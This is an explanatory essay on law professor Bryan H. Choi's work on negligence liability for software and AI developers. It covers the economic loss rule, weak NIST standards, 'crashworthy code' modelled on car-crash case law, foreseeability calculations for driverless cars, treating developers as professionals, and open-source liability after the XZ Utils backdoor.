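# Bryan H. Choi on software malpractice, crashworthy code and liability for AI developers

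## Why faulty software has rarely led to liability

Software makers in the United States are seldom held liable for the harm their programs cause. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled computers worldwide and cost about $10 billion. Commentators largely agreed that the company had cut corners. Yet Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, found that developers face essentially no negligence liability for business losses of this kind.

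Bryan H. Choi, an American law professor, has spent much of his career studying how courts should treat people who write faulty software. He has a computer science degree (2003) and a law degree (2007), both from Harvard. He taught at Ohio State University from 2016 to 2025 and has since moved to the University of Colorado, according to his curriculum vitae. Choi (2019) insists in *Crashworthy Code* that nobody can write error-free code, so a court can learn little from a program's failure alone about whether its makers did anything wrong.

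### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence means liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. It is mostly judge-made state law, so the details vary. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists the usual elements as duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. The injured person must show that each element was more likely than not present.

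In a case that came before a Washington appeals court in 2009, a software flaw made a heart monitor malfunction and burn a patient's heart. To win in negligence, such a patient must first show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care. That is normally easy, since modern courts recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. The patient must then prove breach, meaning that the people who designed, wrote or tested the software took less care than the law required. For factual cause, the patient must show that the burn would not have happened without that carelessness, and the manufacturer may answer that more testing would not have caught the flaw. Proximate cause excludes harms too remote or unforeseeable to blame on the defendant, though the manufacturer need not have foreseen exactly how the accident happened. Finally, the patient must have been injured. If a nurse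 had noticed the fault and unplugged the machine in time, the patient would have no claim, even if the software had been written carelessly.

Most of Choi's work concerns breach, including whether courts should consider it at all. He chooses among four rules, which put different burdens on the patient.

The default standard is reasonable care. The patient must prove that the developers did less than a reasonably prudent developer would have done, and a jury usually decides. The test is objective, so a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver are held to the same standard on the road. Following industry practice is not always a defence, because a whole industry can fall short of what is reasonable. Sometimes a legislature sets the standard in advance, as with traffic laws, and breaking the statute then counts as proof of breach, which is called negligence per se.

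Under customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant departed from accepted practice in their field. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that the jury may not then ask whether the practice itself was reasonable. If a field has competing schools of thought, a defendant who followed a minority school has taken due care, even if most colleagues disapprove. Courts reserve this standard for recognised professions, and Choi argues that software development should be one.

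Under strict liability, the patient has to prove only that the monitor caused the burn, not that the manufacturer was at fault. Supporters argue that the manufacturer knows best how to prevent harm and will use that knowledge if it would otherwise have to pay damages.

Products liability falls in between. The patient must prove that the monitor was defective and that the defect caused the burn, and the court looks at the product more than at the people who made it. Judges first meant this rule to be strict too, but Choi points out that ideas of reasonableness now govern most of it. He also distrusts the fiction that a product can be faulty independently of its makers. The rule applies only to products, and Musser notes that courts have split on whether software is one.

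### Why most claims fail before anyone examines the code

The heart-monitor patient had a great advantage over CrowdStrike's customers because the patient was physically injured. Margot Kaminski, reviewing *Crashworthy Code* for Jotwell, contrasted a laptop that loses the latest draft of an article with a self-driving mower that runs over its owner's foot. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, readily recognises the injured foot as a harm but may not recognise the lost draft.

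The doctrine behind this is the economic loss rule, under which negligence law usually gives no compensation for purely financial loss. Musser gives two justifications for the rule. When the parties are strangers, courts fear unlimited liability, because a moment's oversight could cause losses large enough to bankrupt even a rich defendant. The second justification applies to parties to a contract, who could have bargained over who would bear the loss. A buyer who failed to do so should not get a better deal from a court afterwards.

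Neither justification is specific to software, but the rule reduces liability in other industries and nearly eliminates it for software, because most freestanding programs control nothing physical. When they fail, they shut down computers, expose private records or delete files, and the loss is purely financial. Courts have allowed suits over a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a faulty chip, and over a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died, but in both cases the code was part of a tangible product. Even so, the plaintiffs in the baby-monitor case lost in South Carolina's highest court in 2012 because their expert testimony on the computer science was inadequate.

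The economic loss rule varies by state. Florida's highest court has confined it to products liability. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota, hearing claims over a data breach at the retailer Target, reviewed the law of eleven states and concluded that in six of them the rule did not bar the claims at the outset. The exception that matters most for Choi is professional malpractice (negligence by a member of a recognised profession), where a client can recover purely financial losses. Treating developers as professionals would therefore change how a jury judges their work, and could also allow some claims that the rule now bars.

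Software companies also protect themselves through licences, which users accept before installing a program and which commonly disclaim implied warranties, waive liability in tort or cap damages. Musser reports that courts routinely enforce these terms, even when customers could not negotiate them. An enforced waiver can cancel duties that the economic loss rule does not affect, including the duty to avoid physical injury. A customer could still sue if the company had expressly promised that its program was secure, but few companies make that promise.

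Both barriers remove the duty of care, so the case ends before anyone asks how the developers designed, reviewed or tested the code. More broadly, Choi wrote in *Software As a Profession* (2019) that courts and commentators had turned to immunity, strict liability or cyber insurance, all of which let them avoid examining how people actually develop software. This avoidance reinforces itself, because judges who never reach the question of breach leave later judges with few decisions about what careful development looks like.

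The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have both pursued companies after security failures, but their penalties do not compensate the people harmed. In 2020 a commission created by Congress proposed liability for companies that leave known security flaws unpatched, and in 2023 the Biden administration called for legislation on software liability. When Musser wrote in November 2025, the law had barely changed.

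Musser thinks most of the reform proposals are wrong to attach liability only to vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit, and not to other bugs. Under those proposals, the Ukrainian company Linkos Group could be liable for the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which state-backed Russian hackers inserted malicious code into its accounting software, even though it almost certainly could not have prevented the attack. CrowdStrike would not be liable, because no attacker was involved. Musser would instead treat software development as a professional practice, under rules like those for malpractice, and let only people in a contractual or nearly contractual relationship with the developer recover damages. Limiting who can sue addresses the fear of ruinous liability, but outsiders who lose money when a failure spreads would still go uncompensated.

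### Why written standards have not filled the gap

If courts have not defined careful software development, perhaps an expert body could. The usual candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards but cannot enforce them itself. Ohio has acted on this idea since 2018 by giving businesses a defence against data-breach suits if their written security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. The statute lists six frameworks, and the first three are NIST documents.

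In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, first published by Lawfare in March 2024, Choi (2025) argues that NIST's software documents cannot serve as standards because they require very little.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first issued in 2014, is in practice a manual for self-assessment. An organisation records its current protections, then sets a target by choosing which of the many listed items to include. In one item, NIST advises organisations to fix newly found vulnerabilities or document them as "accepted risks". The details are in another NIST document, where the metrics to monitor, the frequency of checks and the time allowed for repairs are all "organization-defined". The framework has four tiers of readiness, from "partial" to "adaptive", but NIST warns that they do not represent levels of maturity.

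NIST's 2022 framework for secure software development follows the same pattern. It recommends using whatever secure coding practices are appropriate to the programming language and environment. It sets no firm deadline for repairing a flaw and no firm rule on when to warn users or recall a product. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is even broader, with safety, fairness, privacy and explainability among its aims, and it leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable thresholds to "human judgment".

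Suppose a hospital sues a software company over a security breach, and the company replies that it followed the Cybersecurity Framework at the first tier. A court could not easily use that fact to decide whether the company took reasonable care. The framework doesn't prescribe any conduct for the first tier, and each company defines the tier for itself, so the court could not compare the company with others at the same tier. Choi also finds no correlation between higher tiers and fewer failures. In his account, organisations that adopt a framework usually produce paperwork to justify what they were already doing. He is therefore scathing about laws that treat adoption as proof of reasonable care. He is only slightly less critical of the idea that ignoring a framework should count as carelessness, because nobody has clearly shown that organisations that ignore one do worse.

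Choi accepts that a well-made standard could still help a plaintiff prove breach, or even support a claim of negligence per se. A defendant's compliance with the standard would be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof.

NIST has tried to write firmer rules before. A 1965 statute required it to develop uniform federal standards for computing, and it had issued more than a hundred by the mid-1980s. Those on narrow matters such as data formats worked well enough, but those on how to develop software did not. In 1976 NIST published detailed instructions on documentation, and six years later it admitted that many software users had never heard of them. In 1983 it recommended that developers draw up a full testing plan before writing any code. Projects run on this plan-first model tended to overrun their budgets and miss what users needed, while commercial firms that ignored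 the government's standards produced better software for less money. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all its computing standards outside encryption and information security.

Choi concludes that NIST failed chiefly because experts had no consensus for it to write down. Other explanations are possible. NIST complained throughout its first decade that it lacked money and staff, and congressional auditors agreed. Some scholars suspect that the software industry exaggerates the technical obstacles to keep standards weak. Choi replies to this suspicion that NIST may write its own rules where private bodies have agreed on none, and that its software standards were already loose when its influence was greatest. The Defense Department's experience is better evidence on the question of money. In 1987 the department made its own programming language, Ada, mandatory. Although it had far more power over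 its suppliers than NIST ever had, many projects ignored the order or manipulated the waiver process. The department dropped the mandate in 1997.

Encryption is the main exception. NIST adopted one encryption standard in 1977 and, after an open competition, a stronger one in 2001, and both came into wide use. An encryption algorithm is a piece of mathematics with a single function, so experts can compare the strength and speed of rival designs, and NIST can test whether a product implements the chosen one correctly. There is no comparable way to judge whether a team designed and tested a large program with enough care.

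That exception leaves room for a more hopeful view. Dempsey (2024), in *Standards for Software Liability*, agrees that existing standards focus on process, and proposes that courts look first at the product. The MITRE Corporation keeps a list of common software weaknesses under a government contract, and Dempsey would build a legal minimum from definitions of that kind. A court could then look for a listed flaw in the code without ruling on how the developer worked. This approach avoids much of Choi's criticism of NIST, at least for familiar mistakes, and Choi himself approves of the lists of worst security practices that some organisations have begun to compile. The disagreement is about cases where a developer has avoided the well-known errors and the program has failed anyway.

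For those cases, Choi (2022), in *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards*, doubts that a new federal agency would do better than NIST. People turn to agencies for expertise, uniformity and efficiency. But software has grown more complex than its experts can master, and bringing more of them together does not supply the knowledge they all lack. Involving more interested parties does not help either if none of them can say which methods make software safe. He would have institutions collect evidence of what developers actually do and build a record of the field's norms and customary practices.

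## Crashworthy code: liability for failing unsafely

When a developer has avoided the well-known errors and the program still injures someone, a court needs another way to judge the developer. Choi had already proposed one in his 2019 paper *Crashworthy Code*. It argues that courts should ask whether the maker designed the machine to stay reasonably safe after a software error, and stop asking whether the maker could have prevented the error. He took the idea from American car-accident cases of the late 1960s.

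### Why testing cannot find every error

A program can take different routes through its code, which programmers call control paths. For example, it might brake if a sensor detects an obstacle and continue otherwise. Ten independent two-way branches like this give 2^10 paths, or 1,024. Forty give about 1.1 trillion, which would take almost thirteen days to test at a million paths a second. Sixty would take more than 36,000 years. Large commercial programs contain many thousands of branches, so their developers can test only a sample of the paths.

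Testing a sample of conditions works well for many physical products. An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes can be fairly sure that it will hold nine. Software lacks this continuity. A program may handle the values 9 and 11 correctly but fail at 10, because 10 sends it down an untested path. A mathematical proof can cover every path, but it shows only that the code matches a written specification, and nobody has written a complete specification of how a pedestrian looks to a camera.

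Choi concludes that the amount of testing is a poor measure of care. A company could spend any sum on quality assurance and "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled" (quoted in Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review). After an accident, an expert can point to the one faulty line and make it look inexcusable in hindsight, even if the developers took the same care over it as over thousands of lines that worked.

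Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a five-part series on software liability, draws the opposite conclusion, treating the difficulty of writing nearly bug-free software as a reason for liability. It also doubts that users, whose own security habits are poor, will create enough demand for better code. Choi replies that damages for failing to prevent errors would delay useful machines without improving software, because makers cannot eliminate the errors by spending more. His argument is weaker for the familiar mistakes on published lists, which developers know how to avoid, than for obscure errors.

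### Why courts can no longer avoid the problem

As long as software failures mostly caused financial losses, judges could dismiss the claims without looking at the code. They cannot easily dismiss claims over cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software acts on the physical world, such as driverless cars and networked medical devices. When these systems fail, they can injure people, and tort law has long compensated physical injuries. Kaminski stresses that Choi considers software special because of the way it fails, not the harm it does, and that physical injuries make those failures harder for courts to ignore.

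Choi sorts earlier writers into three camps. "Consumer protectionists" want manufacturers to pay for accidents caused by autonomous software, since companies can prevent accidents most cheaply and spread the cost most widely. They favour strict liability or no-fault insurance. Rustad (2022) later took this side in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*. "Technology protectionists" fear that lawsuits will stop valuable inventions and ask for immunity, often in exchange for supervision by a regulator. "Doctrinal conventionalists" expect existing law to cope. Casey (2019) agrees in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, which calls proposals to overturn ordinary liability unnecessary and would "let the robot speak for itself" in deciding who was at fault.

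Choi considers the consumer protectionists' remedies unworkable. He agrees with the conventionalists that the law can adapt, but says they have not explained how. A judge who applies ordinary negligence to a driverless car still has to decide how much error is too much. He thinks the whole debate is "stuck on crash prevention", and he looked for a body of law that had overcome the same problem.

### What the courts did about car crashes

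In February 1964 Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a Chevrolet Corvair. The car's solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres and ended directly in front of the driver, so the impact drove it back into his head. Larsen claimed that other cars protected their drivers better against this movement, and that a better design would have prevented his injuries or made them less severe. He did not claim that the shaft had caused the collision.

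General Motors answered that it had no duty to make a car safe to crash in, because nobody intends a car to collide with anything. The trial judge agreed, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some time be in an accident that injured or killed someone. Collisions were therefore "statistically inevitable", and a manufacturer that knew this had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. This duty became known as crashworthiness.

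The court limited the duty. A manufacturer did not have to build an accident-proof car, "or even one that floats on water", and the state of the art at the time determined what was reasonable. If a bad design had not caused the accident, the manufacturer would pay only for the injury the design added. General Motors objected that juries could not separate the added injury from the rest. The judges replied that juries already make such divisions, for example when they value land before and after the government takes part of it. The company also wanted to leave safety standards to Congress, which had passed a vehicle safety law in 1966. But that law expressly preserved common-law claims, even against manufacturers that met the federal standards.

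The ruling allowed Larsen to try to prove that General Motors had been careless, but did not find that it had been. The law remained unsettled. Hoenig and Werber (1971), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, called the doctrine untenable, and in 1974 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, still had to choose between two conflicting lines of cases. Choi is therefore borrowing a rule that took years to win acceptance even for cars, which jurors could see and touch.

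### From cars to code

Choi takes two lessons from these cases. First, courts can hold a maker liable for failing to mitigate the harm from an accident, as well as for failing to prevent the accident. If software errors are as inevitable as collisions, the maker's duty is to make those errors less dangerous. Second, courts can divide the code into parts and judge only one of them. A judge can set aside the original error and ask whether the maker included adequate software fault tolerance, meaning design that keeps a system safe after part of its software has failed. The judge then need not decide whether millions of lines of driving software were good enough.

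Engineers have several established ways to make code crashworthy. The simplest is a check on the program's own output, which might reject a command to turn the wheel sharply at motorway speed. With a recovery block, the system tests the main program's result and, if the result is unacceptable, returns to its earlier state and runs a differently written alternative. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system compares their answers. Engineers can also run copies of a single program on different inputs, for instance from sensors in different places. The last three methods all assume that programs written differently, or copies given different inputs, will fail differently. In practice, the failures are not fully independent, since teams working from the same faulty specification can all make the same mistake.

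Some weaknesses in a fallback are easy to describe to a jury. Safety engineer Philip Koopman's *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) warns that any line of code on a processor can have arbitrary effects elsewhere on that processor, so a backup that shares a chip with the main program may fail along with it. A court could ask whether the backup ran on separate hardware, and whether the maker had ever deliberately disabled the main program to see what happened. These questions are narrower than whether the whole program was well written. They also match engineering practice in spaceflight. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) advises builders of critical systems both to reduce faults before launch and to detect and limit the effects of errors in flight.

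An invented example shows how the damages would work. A driverless car's object-detection software fails to register a stopped lorry, and the car hits it at full speed. The passenger's injuries cost $500,000. At trial, experts show that an independent radar check would have triggered the brakes, slowing the car before impact and reducing the cost of the injuries to $100,000. If the jury finds that a reasonable maker would have fitted such a check, the maker owes the $400,000 difference. On this theory, the passenger cannot recover the other $100,000, and a maker that had fitted an adequate check would owe nothing, however foolish the original error was.

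The analogy with cars is inexact because a software crash starts before the collision. In *Larsen* the crash was the collision itself, so a better design could only reduce the harm it caused. Choi places the duty for software "between the onset and the end of a code crash event", and in that interval a good fallback may stop the car before it hits anything. If the radar check would have avoided the lorry altogether, the added injury is the whole $500,000. Choi's theory narrows what a plaintiff must prove about the code, but it does not always reduce what the manufacturer has to pay.

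Juries have already heard evidence about missing safeguards. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a Toyota Camry that had accelerated unintentionally. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), two software experts who studied the source code concluded that it was full of bugs and had gaps in its failsafes. The jury found "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could set punitive damages. Critics of the trial still dispute that a software fault caused the crash. Choi's test would not have avoided that dispute, because a plaintiff must show that the software failed before blaming the lack of a fallback.

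### Who decides how much fault tolerance is enough

Kaminski's review is almost entirely favourable. She calls the article "a thoughtful way out of the impasse" and praises Choi for using old case law to answer a new problem. As she describes the test, courts would inspect the code to see whether it used reasonable fault-tolerance techniques. But deciding what is "reasonable" raises much of the original difficulty again. A fallback is also software and has its own errors, and after any accident an expert can think of one more backup that would have helped. If engineers disagree about how many backups a car needs, courts will face the same lack of consensus that defeated NIST.

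Choi answers that the inquiry is at least smaller and that the techniques are already known. He has a point, since a program that only has to slow a car and pull over has far fewer paths than one that drives it through a city, so its makers can test it much more thoroughly. A maker with no fallback at all would be an easy case, but it is harder to judge a maker who chose one respectable technique when the plaintiff's expert prefers another. *Crashworthy Code* identifies the right part of the program for courts to examine, but does not specify how much protection is enough.

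Jurors may set that level very high. Marchant (2020) expects them to be particularly harsh on driverless cars. Because such cars can avoid more collisions than human drivers, a plaintiff may argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers could then pay more in total even as accidents fall. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, proposes a larger role for the federal road-safety regulator, which would use the industry's tracking data and simulations to revise its rules repeatedly. Choi doubts that agencies know enough to set software standards, but the two approaches can coexist, because the court in *Larsen* treated federal rules as a minimum and left courts free to require more.

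According to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman has called for changes to tort law and would apply a different standard, holding a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a broader comparison of its cars' crash record with the average for human drivers.

A court cannot use an average to decide whether a particular car failed safely. Suppose a driverless car enters a closed construction zone and hits a worker. Under Choi's test, the court would examine what the car did after its software misjudged the road. The court could not determine that from even an excellent record elsewhere.

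### Calculating which accidents a maker should foresee

No fallback can cover every conceivable accident, so a court also needs to know which ones a maker should have planned for. Choi returned to this problem with four computer scientists and legal researchers, partly under a federal grant he shared with Lu Feng of the University of Virginia. Their paper, *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025), criticises how manufacturers now handle it. Manufacturers simulate events, record the range of speeds and other variables, and treat what falls within that range as foreseeable. If nobody simulated a child chasing a ball into the road, the child's death counts as unforeseeable, and the maker benefits from having left that event out.

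*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, rejects a similar excuse for autonomous AI agents. It argues that developers should not escape responsibility merely because the exact chain of events leading to an injury was new or obscure.

Kraus and colleagues start from a formula that American judges use in negligence cases, B < P × L. B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. They first build a library of driving scenarios. One expert assembles the scenarios, another checks that they are realistic and complete, and the two revise them until the simulated car behaves reasonably. The burden is the difference in cost between what the real car planned to do and what the reasonable car would have done. They estimate the loss from average accident costs: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury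 and $7,100 for a crash without injury.

The child and the ball serve as the worked example. On a quiet street, slowing and stopping raises the car's cost from 9,000 to 37,000, a burden of 28,000. Three seconds before impact, the chance of a death is 60%, of a serious injury 25% and of no accident 15%. The expected loss is

0.60 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965.

The loss far exceeds the burden, so the accident was foreseeable and the car should have stopped. On a busy highway, an abrupt stop could cause a deadly rear-end collision, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. The expected loss, measured two seconds before impact, is 868,190, so the method classes the accident as unforeseeable and the car's decision to continue as acceptable.

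The highway result depends heavily on treating a fatal collision from behind as certain, as the example in effect does by setting the burden above the cost of a death. If such a collision killed someone only a quarter of the time, the burden would fall to roughly 476,000, and the same accident would become foreseeable. Using this balance to test foreseeability also poses a legal difficulty. Courts normally use it to decide whether a defendant took enough care, as in a passage quoted in *Larsen*, and a danger can be foreseeable even when avoiding it would cost too much. The calculation is better suited to Choi's earlier question of which fallback a reasonable maker would provide. It shows, for instance, that "stop immediately" may be adequate on a side street but dangerous on a highway.

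Kraus and colleagues present the method as a research agenda and do not claim that courts could use it yet. They have no agreed set of correct answers to test it against. They also reject a simple comparison with human drivers, because a car may predict movement better than a person but fail to interpret a cyclist's attempt to make eye contact.

### Failures that injure nobody

Choi confines *Crashworthy Code* to machines that can cause physical injury, but the engineering idea applies more widely. A company can send an update to a small group of computers first, or let a computer return to its last working version after several failed starts. Such precautions could limit an outage like CrowdStrike's. A data breach is harder to contain afterwards because nobody can make a stolen record secret again, but encryption and separate storage can reduce what a thief obtains.

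The legal idea does not apply as widely. Crashworthiness helps a court decide whether a maker took enough care, but the economic loss rule and licence waivers usually end a purely financial claim before the court considers that question. *Larsen* also involved a physical injury, and the judges derived the duty from the danger to people on the road. An airline whose computers all shut down at once could show that its supplier had no fallback and still lose. Such a customer would have a better chance under Choi's later proposal to treat software developers as professionals.

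## Software developers as professionals, paid and unpaid

American courts treat software developers as ordinary businesses, not as professionals like lawyers. Choi challenged that classification in *Software as a Profession* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2020). He is mainly interested in how juries judge developers' work, and he wants them to apply the customary care standard, as they do to doctors.

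### Why courts have refused

The legal category of professionals is small. It includes doctors and lawyers, and a few courts have added accountants, architects, engineers, social workers and sports coaches. The Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law that judges often follow, differ on other occupations. The Second Restatement would add airplane pilots, plumbers and blacksmiths, while the Third would include insurance agents but not construction contractors.

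Software developers appear on none of these lists. In *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021), a short version of his argument for programmers in Communications of the ACM, Choi reports that every court to consider the question had declined to treat developers as professionals. Tobey writes slightly more cautiously in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) that courts had rejected software malpractice "almost universally".

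The leading case is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital*, which a federal court in New Jersey decided in 1992. The judge wrote that "a profession is not a business" and listed the traits that distinguish a profession. Professionals have long formal training and a licence to practise. They follow a code of ethics stricter than the marketplace demands, and their profession disciplines those who break it. They put social responsibility ahead of money and behave honourably even outside work. The judge found that software developers lacked these traits.

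Many people in computing concluded that they should acquire them. Universities formalised the accreditation of computing degrees, and some engineers called for state licences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing, approved a major revision of its ethics code in the year of the decision and another in 2018, but these efforts did not persuade the courts.

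Choi thinks the list itself is the problem. Early twentieth-century sociologists wanted to know what separated "gentlemanly" occupations such as medicine, law and the clergy from common ones, so they listed what the established professions had in common. Later critics accused them of presenting class distinctions as theory. The list also doesn't explain why a jury should treat a doctor differently from a mechanic.

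### A test based on judgment

Choi argues that customary care should replace reasonable care only when the work depends on judgment because the underlying science is uncertain, when some bad outcomes are unavoidable, and when society needs the work done anyway.

The part about judgment requires more than skill. Electricians know far more about wiring than jurors do, but they largely agree on how to wire a house safely. If the house burns down, their shared rules show what the electrician should have done. But two good doctors may disagree about the same patient, and neither can prove the other wrong. Choi groups software with medicine. Developers argue over languages, testing methods and ways of organising a project, with little evidence to settle the matter. NIST's failure to write firm standards supports him. But a developer who makes a familiar mistake found on published lists looks more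 like an electrician who has ignored the wiring code.

Unavoidable failure matters because it exposes careful people to lawsuits. Doctors treat patients who will probably die, and lawyers defend clients who will probably lose. Barbers rarely injure anyone, so they have little need for a special rule. Choi already argued in *Crashworthy Code* that software errors are unavoidable and easy to condemn in hindsight. He therefore considers liability under the reasonable-care standard "essentially random and unpredictable".

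Tiger keepers do dangerous and uncertain work, but they fail the requirement of social need because they could all quit without much loss to anyone else. If fear of lawsuits drove away doctors, the hardest cases would go untreated. Hospitals, banks and power companies now depend on software much as patients depend on doctors. Mobile games are harder to defend as an essential service, but medicine also has inessential branches, such as cosmetic surgery, whose practitioners are still doctors. Choi would let courts settle the profession's boundaries case by case, as they did when they considered whether dentists and nurse practitioners belonged to the medical profession.

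### What would change in court

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a fatal overdose because of a software error. Its developers had reviewed one another's code and run thousands of simulated doses, but had not used a mathematical proof to check the dose calculation. Under a reasonable care standard, they could show that most pump makers work this way, but the jury could still decide that all of them should use proofs.

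Under customary care, the family would need expert witnesses to explain what developers of such pumps accept as good practice, and the jury could decide only whether this team had departed from it. If most experts preferred proofs but a respected minority relied on heavy testing, the team would have taken due care. If the team had skipped code review, and no recognised school of thought approved of that, the family should win. The team would be compared with others doing similar work, so the customs of mobile app developers would not help a maker of medical pumps.

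Many states also require malpractice plaintiffs to file a certificate of merit before trial, in which a qualified expert confirms that the claim has a reasonable basis. In software cases, this requirement would screen out weak claims early but make strong ones more expensive to bring. The parents in the South Carolina baby-monitor case, whose expert evidence proved inadequate, might have lost sooner.

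In return for professional status, developers could lose the ability to cancel their duty of care through licence terms. Courts often refuse to enforce a patient's advance agreement not to sue for malpractice, and legal ethics rules restrict lawyers from asking clients for one. Judges might treat software licences the same way. That might matter more to customers than the change in the jury's instructions, since licence terms now end many cases at the start. It would also give software companies a strong reason to oppose professional status. A single faulty update can reach millions of users, far more people than a surgeon treats, so Musser would limit who can sue.

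A known weakness of customary care is that a whole profession can be careless. Choi (2025) reports in *Tainted Source Code* that scientists had developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from blood plasma by the late 1960s, but the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Several courts responded by letting juries find the standard practice of blood banks unreasonable, and some did so while still claiming to apply a professional standard.

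Deference to custom is weakening in medicine as well. Peters (2024), who advised the drafters of a new Restatement on medical malpractice, endorses its definition of the standard as "competent" care and trusts juries to apply it. He thinks courts already behave much as the new text provides. If he is right, Choi's proposal would give software developers more protection than many doctors now get. That protection is much easier to justify where nobody knows a better method than where an industry has ignored a cheap safeguard, and a court that adopted the proposal would need some way to tell the two situations apart.

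### Whether licences must come first

Choi rejects three common beliefs about professional status. One is that professionals must meet a higher standard. In *Heidtman Steel Products v. Compuware*, another software case, the court reasoned that professionals have special knowledge and must therefore take greater care than ordinary people. Choi regards customary care as a different standard, and sometimes a more lenient one.

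He also denies that professional status is a reward for earning the public's trust. The people who revised the ACM's code in 1992 hoped it would persuade the public that computing professionals deserved confidence, respect and better pay. On Choi's theory, a judge can treat developers as professionals without admiring them, as long as the judge accepts that jurors cannot reliably distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

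The last belief Choi rejects is that an occupation must have licences and a code of ethics before courts will recognise it as a profession. Many who otherwise sympathise with him disagree on this point. In *Software Engineering* (2021), Parnas argues that software development will not become an engineering discipline until legislation requires licences for people who create certain kinds of software. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma makes a similar case about AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) and criticises Choi by name.

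Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in only four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested and considered none of them ready for patients, but some were already in use. Sharma would require engineers to train, pass a test of competence and obtain a licence before building commercial AI. Tribunals of their peers could revoke the licence. She argues that Choi's approach captures only part of this, because a new standard of care will not reform the work unless the field also has institutions to govern it and a culture of responsibility.

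Choi had already answered the general point in Communications of the ACM, where he called the assumption that ethics must come first "exactly backward". Under ordinary negligence, showing that the conduct was ethical does not help a developer if the jury finds it unreasonable. Under customary care, the outcome depends on accepted practice, so a code of ethics that reflects what good developers do would count as evidence, and the people writing it would have a reason to make it precise. The Jotwell reviewer of his later work on AI expects the same effect for AI ethics principles. Choi would not require accreditation either. In *Tainted Source Code* he defines a software professional by the work the person does, and describes Sharma's position as the conventional view.

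A licensing exam also needs agreed answers, which the experts do not have. Courts could begin without them, because they would ask only whether some respected part of the field works the way the defendant did. Sharma replies that the lack of agreement is the reason to build institutions, which would force the field to mature.

Nearly three decades of voluntary ACM codes had not changed the law by 2021, which gives Choi some support. This does not show that legal recognition would have produced better codes, and no court has tested that. Choi's account also does not answer Sharma's reasonable point that an engineer could more easily refuse a manager who wants to release an unsafe product if releasing it put the engineer's licence at risk. After a malpractice suit the employer normally pays, so the individual engineer has less to lose by complying.

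### Volunteers and the XZ Utils attack

Companies do not write most of the code they sell. Much of it is open-source, meaning that anyone may use, study and change it, and its developers are often unpaid. An audit of 1,067 commercial codebases found open-source code in 96% of them and high-risk security flaws in 74%.

XZ Utils, a program for compressing data, comes with almost every installation of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 an account called JiaT75 began contributing useful work. The next year other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control, and in January 2023 he let JiaT75 change the code directly. In February 2024 JiaT75 released an update containing a backdoor, a hidden way to break into other people's computers. Another developer, Andres Freund, noticed it before it spread widely.

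Most reformers would make the companies that sell finished software responsible for the code they include in it. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the Biden administration took a similar position in 2023. Choi thinks sellers cannot handle this responsibility alone. The average Java application relies on 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year, and the people who maintain a component usually know best how it can fail.

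### Donated food and donated blood

Choi argues that the law has long allowed suits against volunteers, who are usually defended on the ground that it seems unfair to sue someone over a gift. American courts did protect charities from negligence claims starting in 1876, and about forty states adopted the rule, but most abandoned it from the 1940s onward. In 1942 a federal appeals court wrote that "one who undertakes to aid another must do so with due care."

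Lawmakers later worried that lawsuits would discourage gifts of food. All fifty states passed laws to protect donors, and Congress did the same in 1996. The federal act protects people who give apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they commit gross negligence (failure to use even slight care) or intentional misconduct. Blood was a harder problem, because early tests could not detect every infection. Nearly all states ruled out strict liability for tainted blood but kept liability for negligence.

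These laws also answer the objection that open-source code is too valuable to endanger. By one estimate Choi cites, companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open-source code. Lawmakers considered food and blood donations vital too, and still left injured people a way to sue. The comparison shows that people can keep donating when they may be held liable, but not that programmers would react as food donors did. A 2006 study found no lawsuits against food donors, so the food donation law offers little evidence of how donors behave when people sue them. A grocer also hands over a box of food once, while a maintainer may have to look after a program for years and can simply stop.

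### Duties for donors, platforms and researchers

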